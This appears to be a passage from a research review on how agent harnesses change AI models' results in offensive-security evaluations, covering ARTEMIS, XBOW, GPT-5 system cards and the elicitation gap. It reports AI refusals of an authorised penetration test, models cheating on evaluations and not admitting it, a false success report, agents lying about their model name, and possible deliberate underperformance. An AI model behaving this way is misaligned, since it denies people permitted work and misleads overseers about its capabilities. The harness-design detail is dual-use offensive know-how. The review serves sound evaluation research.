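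Feedback raised the average success rate from 19.3% to 36.4% across seven models in Claude Code, but only from 3.2% to 7.2% across five models in Terminus 2. The difference between harnesses was not explained by more tool calls. Kimi succeeded more often in its developer's own harness, where it made a median of 68 tool calls per task, than in Terminus 2, where it made about 240.

Shi and colleagues also varied GLM-5.1's reasoning effort in Claude Code. With feedback, meaning the agent could test its inputs, it solved 15 tasks at low effort, 17 at medium and 23 at high. Without feedback, it solved four, two and 11. Going from low to high effort therefore added eight tasks with feedback and seven without. Switching from Terminus 2 to Claude Code at the default effort raised GLM-5.1's success rate by 21.6 points with feedback, or about 13 tasks, but made no difference without it.

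Reasoning effort may also have affected the comparison on Conduit. GPT-5.5 ran at a very high effort setting, while the other three models had no comparable setting. If extra reasoning lets a model work out how functions connect without a call graph, GPT-5.5 might benefit more from one at lower effort, but Galea Curmi and Wilde did not test this.

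## ARTEMIS and XBOW: specialised systems on live targets

Galea Curmi and Wilde studied a real product but confirmed its flaws on an isolated copy. In a live penetration test, a careless scan can slow a service that people are using, and nobody knows in advance how many flaws there are.

Few researchers have compared harnesses under these conditions. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Stanford, did so on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks. They presented the work, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

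Ten security professionals took part. Each received $2,000 and worked for about ten hours. They were given a Kali Linux machine and an account with a student's permissions. Six existing agents and two versions of the researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, worked from the same kind of machine. A researcher monitored each agent's run and could stop it at any time.

### How ARTEMIS works

Lin and colleagues built ARTEMIS to keep working for much longer than other agents. OpenAI's Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes on the university network. CyAgent, the simple agent from the Cybench experiments, ran for just under two hours.

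ARTEMIS begins by writing a long list of tasks and subtasks. A supervisor model works through the list by starting sub-agents, reading their logs and sending them further instructions. Each sub-agent is a modified copy of Codex. Before a sub-agent starts, a separate module writes a prompt for its task that suggests command-line tools and repeats the limits of the test. Up to eight sub-agents worked at once, and the average was 2.82.

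A triage module checks each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. It first rejects anything out of scope or already reported, then tries to reproduce the flaw and assigns a severity. If a finding fails, the module sends the supervisor the reason.

If the supervisor ends its work before time runs out, the harness summarises the work so far, clears the context and starts a new session from the summary. Both versions of ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours this way, but Lin and colleagues scored only the first ten hours for a fair comparison with the professionals.

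### Scoring and second place

The total score adds up two numbers for each valid finding, one for technical difficulty and one for severity. Difficulty depends on D, how hard the flaw is to detect, and E, how hard it is to exploit, both on a scale from 1 to 10:

- D + E, if the participant exploited the flaw;
- D − 0.2E, if the participant only confirmed that it was there.

Severity adds 8 points for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for an informational finding. Exploiting a critical flaw with D = 3 and E = 3 therefore earns 14 points, while only confirming it earns 10.4.

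| Participant | Model | Valid findings | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | None | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | Five alternating supervisors, Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | None | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, one model | GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | None | 3 of 3 | 25.4 |
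| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 0 |
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | None | 0 |
| Incalmo | GPT-5 | None | 0 |

The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 submissions were valid, or 82%.

ARTEMIS finished 5.2 points ahead of the next professional, less than one critical flaw is worth. That professional had noticed a directory server and made a note to look at it later, but never went back. ARTEMIS earned ten points for a weakness in the university's directory service, and those points would have been enough to put the professional ahead.

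The scoring formula also gives points for flaws that were confirmed but not exploited. The component scores imply that two of ARTEMIS's nine flaws were of this kind. They contributed 17.2 points because Lin and colleagues rated both as critical. But several professionals earned points in the same way, and ARTEMIS still ranks second on severity alone, and third on technical difficulty and on the number of valid findings.

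### GPT-5 in three harnesses

No other harness ran the mixture of models behind the second-place result, so that result can't show how much the harness contributed. The cleanest comparison is between the three harnesses that produced findings with GPT-5 alone. ARTEMIS scored 53.2, Codex 38.6 and CyAgent 19.4. GPT-5 outscored five of the professionals with ARTEMIS (one by only 0.2 points), two with Codex and none with CyAgent.

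ARTEMIS's sub-agents are modified copies of Codex, so the difference between the two systems' results mostly comes from what Lin and colleagues added around them, including the supervisor, task-specific prompts, triage module and repeated sessions. With these additions, ARTEMIS produced two more valid findings than Codex and two more rejected ones.

Running time may explain much of that gain. Codex scored 38.6 points in under 20 minutes, while ARTEMIS had ten hours. Nobody restarted Codex with a list of what it had already reported, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 needed a supervisor or only a way to keep it running. Lin and colleagues also ran each configuration once and did not remove parts of ARTEMIS to measure their separate effects.

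On Cybench, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the puzzles with GPT-5, compared with 45.9% for CyAgent. The researchers attribute this small difference to chance. The same two harnesses were 34 points apart on the university network. A puzzle has one target and one goal, so a supervisor has little to organise.

The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS scored 95.2 and the GPT-5 version 53.2. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' strength, and suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 has more security knowledge than GPT-5. Their other results make this doubtful. In CyAgent, Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5 by only 4.2 points on the university network, and it scored lower on Cybench, at 35% against 45.9%. The mixed-model version also changed its supervisor between sessions to bring in different ideas, which the GPT-5 version could not do. That variety, or luck, could account for a good part of the 42-point gap.

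The three scores of zero have different causes. Claude Code and MAPTA, an agent for testing websites, scored zero because they refused the task, so their scores do not show how well either harness can hack. Claude Code had done well with other Claude models in the university contest that Tang and colleagues studied. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models as the two harnesses that refused, but had no refusals, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its design and prompts.

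Incalmo stalled during early reconnaissance but did not refuse the task. Lin and colleagues attribute the stall to its rigid set of tasks. It had succeeded earlier on simulated networks, but those contained flaws its library could exploit. It also accepted only a list of targets, so it did not pass GPT-5 the fuller instructions that most of the other agents received.

### False reports and graphical interfaces

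The reviewers rejected two of the professionals' 71 findings and seven of the 22 that ARTEMIS submitted across both versions. One of those seven was a duplicate.

In one case, ARTEMIS tried a default password, received a web status code that normally means success, and reported that it had logged in. The login had failed, and the site had sent it back to the login page. A person using a browser would have seen this immediately. The triage module may not catch such a mistake, because repeating the request would produce the same misleading code.

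ARTEMIS could not operate a browser through its graphical interface, so it missed one of the most important flaws on the network. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could take control of Windows machines through TinyPilot, a device that shows a computer's screen in a web page and accepts mouse and keyboard input. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS found the device, searched online for known problems with it, reported two minor configuration errors and moved on.

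The lack of a browser helped ARTEMIS in another case. Six professionals broke into a server through its modern management page, but none got into an older server whose encryption was so outdated that their browsers refused to load its page. Both versions of ARTEMIS reached the older server with a command-line program that could ignore the problem.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether ARTEMIS could find four flaws it had missed if it was given hints. They gave the GPT-5 version one attempt at each flaw with each of five levels of hint, from detailed advice to only the machine's name. Each attempt lasted up to two hours. ARTEMIS found the target flaw in eight of the 20 attempts, and each flaw at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that it had the technical skill to exploit flaws, and that its main difficulty was recognising where they might be.

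This is a reasonable reading for three of the flaws, which ARTEMIS found only when it had a hint about the weakness. The TinyPilot results are harder to interpret. According to the paper's results table, ARTEMIS found that flaw with a medium hint and with only the machine's name, but missed it with the most detailed hint. The paper's text instead reports success with the medium and detailed hints. ARTEMIS had only one attempt per condition, so luck could easily produce the pattern in the table.

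### Cost and the limits of the study

Lin and colleagues compare ARTEMIS's cost of about $18 an hour with $60 for a professional penetration tester. The $18 figure applies to the GPT-5 version, which placed seventh among the participants. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the people who watched the agents or reviewed their reports.

The test lasted ten hours, whereas a typical penetration test lasts one or two weeks. The shorter time favoured whoever could cover a large network quickly. ARTEMIS could examine several machines at once, while the best professionals were more likely to use one break-in as a starting point for another, which a longer test might have rewarded more. The highest-scoring professional had the advantage of having done a lot of research on the network's public side before the official start.

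The network also lacked a normal defence, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. This probably helped both the agents and the professionals, but it means the study did not measure whether ARTEMIS could avoid detection.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for useful statistical tests. The scoring also involved judgement, and the team that designed it had built ARTEMIS. They deliberately rewarded difficult exploits more than ordinary penetration testing does. Yet they asked the professionals to work as they normally would for a client, which might mean not pursuing a difficult exploit once its danger was clear.

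### GPT-5 in OpenAI's tests

GPT-5 had already undergone two very different assessments. OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025 with a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers two kinds of hacking task, both using a Linux machine with standard security tools and a harness for running commands.

The first was a set of more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges, from high-school to professional level. GPT-5's main reasoning model had about the same pass@12 score as o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model.

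The second was a group of five simulated networks. OpenAI gave the model a goal and a login key and ran 30 trials on each network. The main reasoning model solved none of them. When OpenAI also gave it a rough plan, the model occasionally solved two of the easier ones.

The smaller GPT-5 reasoning model did better. It solved one network twice without a plan, and with a plan it became the first model to solve the hardest scenario, an attack on an online shop. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the larger model typically produced shorter attempts. The same tendency may explain why Codex stopped so quickly in the Stanford experiment. If so, a harness that made GPT-5 continue would have shown more of what it could do.

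Pattern Labs, a security company, tested the main model separately, allowing 50 turns per attempt and using techniques meant to get the best performance from it. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. These tests showed an improvement over o3, unlike OpenAI's own. Pattern Labs still concluded that GPT-5 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, and would not make it possible to find and exploit flaws that matter in real operations.

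OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, requires extra safeguards for models that reach a threshold called High. OpenAI decided that the GPT-5 series did not reach High for cybersecurity, but added that the models' scores were probably lower bounds because a better harness could raise them substantially.

### GPT-5 in XBOW's platform

Eight days later, the penetration-testing company XBOW reported much better results with the same model. XBOW's platform replaces the browsers and other software that human testers use with tools made for language models. The platform's agents specialise in different kinds of flaw, and a central coordinator decides which leads they follow. Separate programs called validators check every exploit before XBOW reports it.

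Before GPT-5, the platform performed best with a combination of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models. De Moor and Ziegler (2025) report in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that the pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark rose from 55% with that combination to 79% with GPT-5. XBOW also repeated a short demonstration on live targets from HackerOne, a service through which organisations invite hackers to report flaws. With GPT-5, the platform broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

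In another comparison on live systems, the platform with GPT-5 found, in a single run, 70% of the flaws that the earlier combination had found, while the earlier combination found only 23% of the flaws found with GPT-5. If both percentages describe the same two runs, the platform found about three times as many flaws with GPT-5.

GPT-5 also built exploits in fewer turns, with a median of 17 compared with 24. De Moor and Ziegler observed that it wrote unusually long sequences of commands, which explored a target and began to exploit it within one turn, so fewer turns do not necessarily mean less work.

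For one kind of flaw, in which an attacker can read files on a server, false reports fell from 18% of findings to none. But for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page, GPT-5 occasionally produced an exploit that XBOW's validator wrongly accepted, so a stronger model can create work for the harness's designers.

### Why the two reports are compatible

De Moor and Ziegler argue, without disputing OpenAI's assessment, that OpenAI tested the model largely on its own and that their platform supplied the help the model had lacked. OpenAI allowed for this possibility in its warning about lower bounds.

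The two reports nevertheless compare different things.

| | OpenAI | XBOW |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Command line with standard security tools | XBOW's own platform |
| Targets | Public puzzles and five simulated networks | An internal benchmark and live systems |
| Comparison | o3 and other OpenAI models | Sonnet and Gemini combined |
| Success | Solving a task at least once in 12 attempts | Finding flaws in one run, or breaking into targets within a fixed time |

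XBOW kept its platform and replaced Sonnet and Gemini with GPT-5, so the "doubling" in the title is the benefit of changing the model. The result doesn't show how much the platform helped GPT-5, because the company did not report how GPT-5 performed on these targets without it. A plain agent with GPT-5 might have found nearly all the same flaws, or hardly any.

The results suggest that one model's advantage over another can depend on the harness. OpenAI saw no progress from o3 to GPT-5, while XBOW gained little from o3 and a great deal from GPT-5. De Moor and Ziegler suggest that early reasoning models tried to solve problems by thinking when they needed to explore. DeepSeek R1, for example, reasoned for many minutes before it sent anything to the target website, then wrote an elaborate exploit in which every address was wrong. But De Moor and Ziegler give no scores for o3, and Pattern Labs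 found that GPT-5 beat o3 without XBOW's platform.

XBOW sells the platform, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise the contrast with OpenAI's tests. It also chose the benchmark and the live targets. The finding on live targets is still hard to reconcile with Pattern Labs' view that GPT-5 would not enable the discovery of operationally relevant flaws, because GPT-5 did enable this, at least for websites, when a larger system directed it.

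Independent tests on XBOW's public web challenges give a better idea of how much the harness mattered for GPT-5. Dhakal and colleagues found that Codex with GPT-5 solved 67% of the challenges. Deng and colleagues tested five older systems with nominally the same model, and the best solved 49%. The two teams used the same targets, but their conditions were not identical. Measuring the gap between OpenAI's harness and XBOW's would require running GPT-5 in both, on the same targets and with the same budget.

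### Later OpenAI ratings and GPT-5.5

As its models improved, OpenAI raised its cybersecurity rating and treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) presented the first general-purpose model with the safeguards for that level. OpenAI again described its results as a lower bound, because longer runs, further training or other harnesses could reveal more ability.

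In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach Critical, the framework's highest level, in cybersecurity. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them. *Path to Astra* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's announcement, reports that the model could do such work without a person directing each step. A Critical rating requires safeguards during a model's development as well as before its release.

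OpenAI had rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as High. The difference in ratings matches the results on AISI's Zero Energy range, which GPT-6 Astra solved and Sol did not. The evidence behind OpenAI's ratings had also changed since GPT-5, whose rating was based largely on puzzles and small simulated networks. Flaws in widely used software show directly what an attacker could gain.

XBOW's results followed the same trend. In *GPT-5.5*, Ziegler (2026) describes a benchmark of open-source applications, each fixed at a version with a known flaw. On XBOW's platform, GPT-5 missed 40% of the flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5 therefore found 60%, well below the 79% pass rate from August 2025, so the two figures probably come from different sets of tasks.

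GPT-5.5 did better without an application's source code than GPT-5 did with it, so in this test about eight months of progress in models improved results more than access to the code did. When GPT-5.5 also had the code, it found so many of the flaws that Ziegler considers the source-code half of the benchmark finished.

GPT-5.5 also did well on tasks that had troubled ARTEMIS. It scored 97.5% on XBOW's test of how accurately a model reads a screen, and it logged into websites in about half as many turns as the next best model. In test cases where an agent should abandon its approach, GPT-5.5 persisted too long half as often as earlier GPT models. Deng and colleagues had built a formula into PentestGPT v2 to decide for the model when to abandon an approach.

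## Which interface choices made a difference

Only the ARTEMIS study provides evidence about harness design, because it tested GPT-5 in several harnesses, while XBOW tested several models in one. But the ARTEMIS study compared whole systems, so it cannot show which part of a harness mattered.

An experiment that changes only one part of a harness gives much better evidence about that part. Few such experiments use security tasks, so studies of coding agents fill some of the gaps. The table grades the evidence on seven choices. "Strong" means researchers changed one part, or one bundle of related parts, and found a clear effect on several models. "Weak" means the test was very small or compared whole systems.

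| Design choice | Best test so far | Evidence that it helps | With stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger actions | Incalmo with and without its five tasks, ten models | Strong | Often unnecessary |
| Typed tools as well as a shell | A coding harness with and without them, four models | Strong for the weakest model, mixed for the rest | Can lower success |
| Persistent sessions | Cybench with and without a pseudoterminal, two models | Weak | Unknown |
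| Trimming old output | A coding harness with and without trimming, four models | Strong | Still helps on long runs |
| Memory outside the context | The same coding harness, and PentestGPT v2 | Mixed | Some benefit in PentestGPT v2 |
| Automatic checks | SWE-Test with and without feedback, seven models | Strong for feedback during a run | Still helps |
| More attempts | Repeated runs of the same agent | Strong | Helps until the agent always succeeds |

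### A full tool set or a shell alone

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains the most careful test of typed tools. They built a small harness in which they could change one component at a time. In one version, the model had eight tools with fixed fields, for reading, writing, editing, listing and searching files, fetching web pages and running shell commands. In the other, it had to do all of this through the shell.

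Researchers tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model and one Mistral model on 500 software repairs from SWE-Bench Verified and 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Model | Repairs, full tool set | Repairs, shell only | Command-line tasks, full tool set | Command-line tasks, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
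| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (128B) | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The smallest model did much worse with only a shell, and the largest did slightly better. Among the command-line results, only the smallest model's difference is too large to explain by chance.

Nemotron-3 30B often failed because it called unavailable tools. Fan and colleagues attribute this to its training, where it learned to use tools for reading and editing files. On the command-line tasks, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such calls, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. Its low score therefore partly reflects a mismatch between the model and the harness.

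The largest model packed several operations into one shell command. This cut its cost by 53% on repairs and 30% on command-line tasks.

Mistral's results show that model size is only part of the explanation. Mistral is about as large as the middle Nemotron model, but its repair score fell 23 points without the tools. About a third of its shell-only repair runs ended before it had edited any file, compared with 1% when it had the tools. On the command-line tasks, it used the shell for 72% of its actions even when every tool was available.

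The full tool set also came with different instructions, a rule against editing a file before reading it, and automatic checks for mistakes in edited code. Some of the benefit may come from these additions. Fan and colleagues ran each setting only once per task.

Penetration testing mostly involves running programs and reading their output, so the command-line tasks are a better guide to it than the code-repair tasks. Checks on edited code would rarely matter. But missing tools could easily affect penetration tests too. An evaluator who gives a small model only a shell may record a low score because the model calls a file editor that does not exist. The evaluator could see these calls in the run's log.

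File tools mostly duplicate shell commands that a strong model can already use. Security tools can contain more expertise, which may be why PentestGPT v2's tools helped GPT-5.2 on web challenges. But that addition also included a way to look up documentation, so the security tools may not account for all of the improvement.

### Tool protocols and command lines

STRIATUM-CTF used the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect its typed tools to the model. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compared MCP with ordinary command-line programs. Across seven harnesses and five models, the agents all did the same six-step job on the code-sharing site GitHub, from finding a reported problem to submitting a fix. The researchers checked the result on GitHub instead of trusting the agent's report.

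In 13 cases, the same model completed the job in the same harness with both interfaces. The MCP run used from 0.43 to 29 times as many input tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93. Runs with identical setups typically differed by a factor of 1.5, so this test could not show which interface uses fewer tokens. Three of 19 runs failed with each interface.

The choice of harness mattered much more. With only the command line available, five widely used harnesses needed between 5 and 28 times as many tokens as two minimal ones. In the most extreme case, a model with 27 billion parameters completed the job with about 17,000 tokens in a minimal harness called Tau, but used 2.4 million to complete it in Codex with MCP attached.

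Part of the token use comes from tool descriptions. Four of the harnesses sent descriptions of all 44 GitHub tools to the model at every turn. A fifth, Hermes, sent seven descriptions and let the model look up the others, and its MCP runs used about a third as many tokens. Hermes differs from the other harnesses in other ways too, so Alier Forment and colleagues treat this explanation as untested.

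The cost result matters for security evaluations that set a token limit, because a harness that wastes tokens leaves the agent fewer turns to attack. The agents' success with the command line is harder to generalise. GitHub has a mature command-line program that appears widely in training data, while a specialised security product may have nothing similar.

In a separate set of 21 runs with MCP connected, only six used the MCP tools exclusively, and another six did the whole job through the shell. Telling the agents which interface to use made little difference, but removing the login details needed for the other one worked much better. Zhuo and colleagues had warned of the same problem with EnIGMA's debugger, and it affects any comparison that leaves a shell available. Unless researchers log which tools the agent called, they may attribute its results to an interface it didn't use.

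### Size of actions

With larger actions, the model has fewer decisions to make and fewer details to get wrong. The strongest evidence is still the experiment that removed Incalmo's five tasks, which Singer and colleagues repeated with ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model reached a goal on six to nine of the ten networks with the five tasks, and on none of them with 19 smaller actions instead.

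Incalmo failed on three networks when language models replaced all its fixed programs. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled only the moves between machines and fixed programs did the rest, it reached a goal on each network. A language model could therefore handle at least one of the large actions, and the earlier failures may have come from errors that built up across several of them.

Stronger models can build large actions themselves. In Fan and colleagues' repair tasks, Nemotron-3 550B's largest edit had a median size of 54 lines with only a shell, compared with 18 with the full tool set. The model also re-edited files less often with only a shell, an average of 1.5 times per task instead of 4.6. A shell lets the model choose how much to do at once, while Incalmo's designers had to set that in advance.

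This is consistent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally succeeding on the Equifax copy without Incalmo. Running a 2026 model on the same networks with both interfaces would show whether large actions still raise its success rate or only save tokens.

### Persistent sessions

A persistent session lets the agent read a program's output before deciding what to type next. In the cleanest test so far, a small comparison on Cybench by Zhang and colleagues, one model did better with a persistent session and the other did worse.

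That test was too small to show a modest benefit. Newer models may also need less help, since they can write a script that does the same job. A better test would use attacks on running programs, where a debugger matters most, and count how often the agent uses the debugger.

### Trimmed output and stored findings

Trimming keeps a long run within the model's context. Fan and colleagues tested a version of their harness that never trimmed and stopped when the context was full. They compared it with four versions that replaced old output with a short note, summarised older messages, or did both. They repeated the comparison with contexts of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens.

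Trimming raised the success rate on repairs by an average of 36 percentage points with the smallest context, but by only three points with the largest. The method of trimming had little effect on success, but combining notes and summaries was usually the cheapest.

Trimming helped the stronger Nemotron models more. With the smallest context, it added about 12 points for the 30B model and 48 for the 550B model, which could solve many more repairs once its runs no longer ended early. The 550B model still gained about six points with the largest context.

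These gains are probably larger than a hacking agent would get, because many harnesses already have a way to keep the context from filling up. The Cybench agent, for example, drops old exchanges. Agents still need to trim their context during long attacks, such as those on the Zero Energy range.

For strong models, better trimming of the history may save money but solve few additional tasks. *HarnessBridge* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) trained a small model to shorten the history an agent sees and reject actions that seem unproductive. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 read an average of 0.99 million tokens with this controller and 9.41 million with the standard harness, and it solved 53.9% of the tasks with either. With the controller, Claude Opus 4.7 used 27% fewer tokens and solved one more task. These counts exclude the tokens the controller itself read.

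The evidence on memory stored outside the model's context differs depending on whether the model chooses when to use it. In some versions of Fan and colleagues' harness, the model could call a tool to retrieve old output that the harness had removed from its context. Across 32 comparisons, this tool was linked to higher success in 15, lower in 14 and no difference in three. In more than half of the settings where the tool was available, no model called it.

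The harness could also store a plan and show it to the model at every turn. Without this plan, Nemotron-3 30B's score on repairs fell from 25.2% to 13.6%, and its median run lasted five turns instead of 40. The 550B model scored about the same either way, but the plan cut its cost by roughly 30%, mostly by reducing repeated checks after an edit.

Stored output may be more useful in a security test than in a coding task. A coding agent can usually reread a file, but an attacker may be unable to make a server repeat a reply, or may attract attention by trying. PentestGPT v2 performed better with memory, which suggests that memory can still help a fairly strong model.

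### Automatic checks and repeated attempts

Automatic checks help most when the agent can learn from them. In SWE-Test, feedback during a run nearly doubled the average success rate in Claude Code, with no other change to the harness.

Checking only at the end seems to help the agent less. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested small models (0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters) on 18 tasks that each required producing files. Their harness, Mingbird, runs six checks before it accepts a task as finished. Turning off all six changed the average score by no more than 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for every model the change could have been due to chance.

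Evaluators still need such checks for scoring. In Wang and Huang's comparison of Mingbird with four other harnesses, 127 of 357 usable runs produced none of the required files. The program ended normally in 85 of those runs, so a test that treated a normal ending as success would have passed all 85. For hacking agents, the check also has to measure the right thing, as ARTEMIS's false report of a login showed.

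The value of more attempts is easy to measure because nothing else has to change. With Incalmo, Sonnet 4 reached a goal in at least one of five trials on 37 of 40 networks, but in all five trials on only 28, so extra attempts mattered on nine networks.

Strong models also benefit from extra attempts when a task has no definite end. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study of Conduit, a single run found, on average, between 68% and 91% of the security flaws that the same model found across two runs. But extra attempts cannot raise a score that is already perfect, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy.

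### Why weak models gained from some interfaces and not others

Small models with Incalmo did better than larger models with only a shell. Of the four models given a call graph on Conduit, Gemma was the weakest and gained the most in percentage terms from the graph and engineered prompt. But Naptime's tools barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo.

One explanation is that some interfaces do part of the model's work, while others help only if the model can use them well. Incalmo carries out an attack step for the model, and a call-graph summary shows it how functions connect. A debugger helps only if the model decides to use it, gives it a suitable input and understands the result. If so, a weak model should benefit from information it receives automatically but struggle when it has to request that information.

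Galea Curmi and Wilde came close to testing this when they provided the Trailmark call graph either as a ready-made summary or mostly on request.

| Model | Change in flaws found when the graph was mostly on request |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −15% |
| Composer-2.5 | −3% |
| GLM-5.1 | −14% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −26% |

Gemma lost the largest share of its findings, which fits the explanation. It rarely used the query tool, yet its cost per run more than doubled. But GPT-5.5 used the tool consistently and still found fewer flaws, so skill with the tool cannot be the only factor. Galea Curmi and Wilde suggest that the queries took effort and that the model lacked the overview it would otherwise have had from the start. With two runs per condition, some of these differences may also be due to chance.

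How much skill an interface requires also depends partly on what the model was trained to do. In Fan and colleagues' results, Nemotron-3 30B gained 15 points on repairs from tools, even though it had to choose them and fill them in correctly. Those tools matched its training, so using them was easier for it than writing shell commands. Li and colleagues' small model learned to query a code graph only after training on examples.

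For a model to succeed, the harness has to take over the step at which the model fails. Taking over other work is not always enough, since the models still failed with Incalmo's 19 small actions.

When Wang and Huang removed a Mingbird rule that blocks repeated calls, their smallest model's score fell by 0.41 and it produced no files on eight of the 18 tasks. The rule stops a loop without relying on the model to detect it. Mingbird's completion checks had little effect, possibly because they can detect missing work but leave the model to do it.

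The explanation therefore holds in a narrower form. Weak models gain when the harness does a step they cannot do, or provides tools they have learned to use. Stronger models can make better use of open-ended tools such as Naptime's debugger, at least until they can build such tools themselves. Naptime's results also depended on the prompt, which at first left out the goal.

This does not mean that weak models generally gain more from a harness. Wang and Huang cite a study of general assistant tasks in which the most capable model gained the most on the harder questions. They also warn that the trend can depend on which harnesses researchers include. In their own data, the best harness's advantage seems to grow with model size if they include a harness that none of the small models could operate properly, but seems to shrink on tasks where the best harnesses already have perfect scores.

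### How defenders can identify a harness

Interface choices also affect what a defender sees. Harnesses differ in how they shorten output, how long they let a command run, and whether they run several commands at once. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) used these differences to identify the harness behind an attack without access to the attacker's computer.

A decoy service appeared to manage software updates and contained three fake credentials. Some harnesses hide parts of passwords and keys before the model reads them, each by its own rules, so the form in which a credential came back gave a clue about which harness was in use. The decoy also delayed its answer to one request, which tested whether the harness would cut the request off, and recorded whether other requests arrived together or one at a time.

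This method identified the correct harness in 92% of runs across four candidates: Hermes, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code. Pasquini and colleagues based their rules on the harnesses' source code and wrote them before the test, so they did not fit them to the results. However, Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so some of the clues that pointed to Claude Code may have come from the model.

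Another possible clue, according to Pasquini and colleagues, is where a harness cuts off long output. A defender could put markers at several points in a long reply and see which ones the agent later used. The researchers did not test this with their decoy.

The rules rely on each harness's normal settings, so an attacker could mislead a defender by changing the time limits or how the harness hides passwords. Changing the model's instructions may be less effective. In a separate test, agents told to give a false model name usually did, but their writing style still identified the model in 77% of runs, compared with 81% without that instruction.

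An interface feature that hides credentials can also distort a security evaluation. It protects a developer's secrets during ordinary work, but it can prevent an attacking agent from using a password it has found. An evaluator who does not know about the feature could mistake the agent's failure for a limit of the model.

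## What differences between harnesses mean for capability evaluations

A harness that hides passwords is only one way to underestimate a model. A low token limit, a missing program or a vague prompt can do the same. The elicitation gap expresses the underestimate as a number. Suppose s(h, b) is a model's score on a fixed set of tasks when it runs in harness h with budget b. The evaluator lists the harnesses and budgets to try, and then

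elicitation gap = highest s(h, b) on the list − reported score

A gap of zero means only that no other set-up on the list scored higher. Adding set-ups to the list can raise the highest score but never lower it. The true maximum stays unknown because no list can include harnesses that haven't been built yet.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a developer's test of its own model as a lower bound on what the model can do. A low score would rule out a danger only if no attacker could find a much better set-up and the model had not deliberately underperformed.

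Even as a lower bound, a score is valid only if the successes are genuine. Memorised solutions and cheating can both inflate it. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Picking the best of many noisy scores also favours lucky ones, so an evaluator should rerun the winning set-up before reporting the gap.

### An invented example

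All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 60% of 50 hacking tasks. The developer tests one model in two harnesses, each with two budgets.

| Invented harness | Tokens per task | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shell | 2.5 million | 21 of 50 | 42% |
| Plain shell | 50 million | 27 of 50 | 54% |
| Shell, debugger and stored findings | 2.5 million | 24 of 50 | 48% |
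| Shell, debugger and stored findings | 50 million | 33 of 50 | 66% |

If the developer reports only the first row, the model appears to be 18 points below the threshold. In the last row, the same model scores 6 points above it, so the elicitation gap is 24 points. Measuring the full gap required both the better harness and the larger budget.

A larger sample would not have corrected the first result. With 21 successes in 50 tasks, the model's true success rate in that set-up is probably between 29% and 56%, entirely below the threshold. More tasks would narrow that range and make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Extra tasks would be more useful for the last row, where the range is about 52% to 78% and includes the threshold.

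### A fixed harness for comparing models

Evaluators can use a fixed, simple harness to compare models under the same conditions. If an evaluator improves the harness every year, a rising score could come from the models or from the harness. AISI accepts lower scores on its short tasks for this reason.

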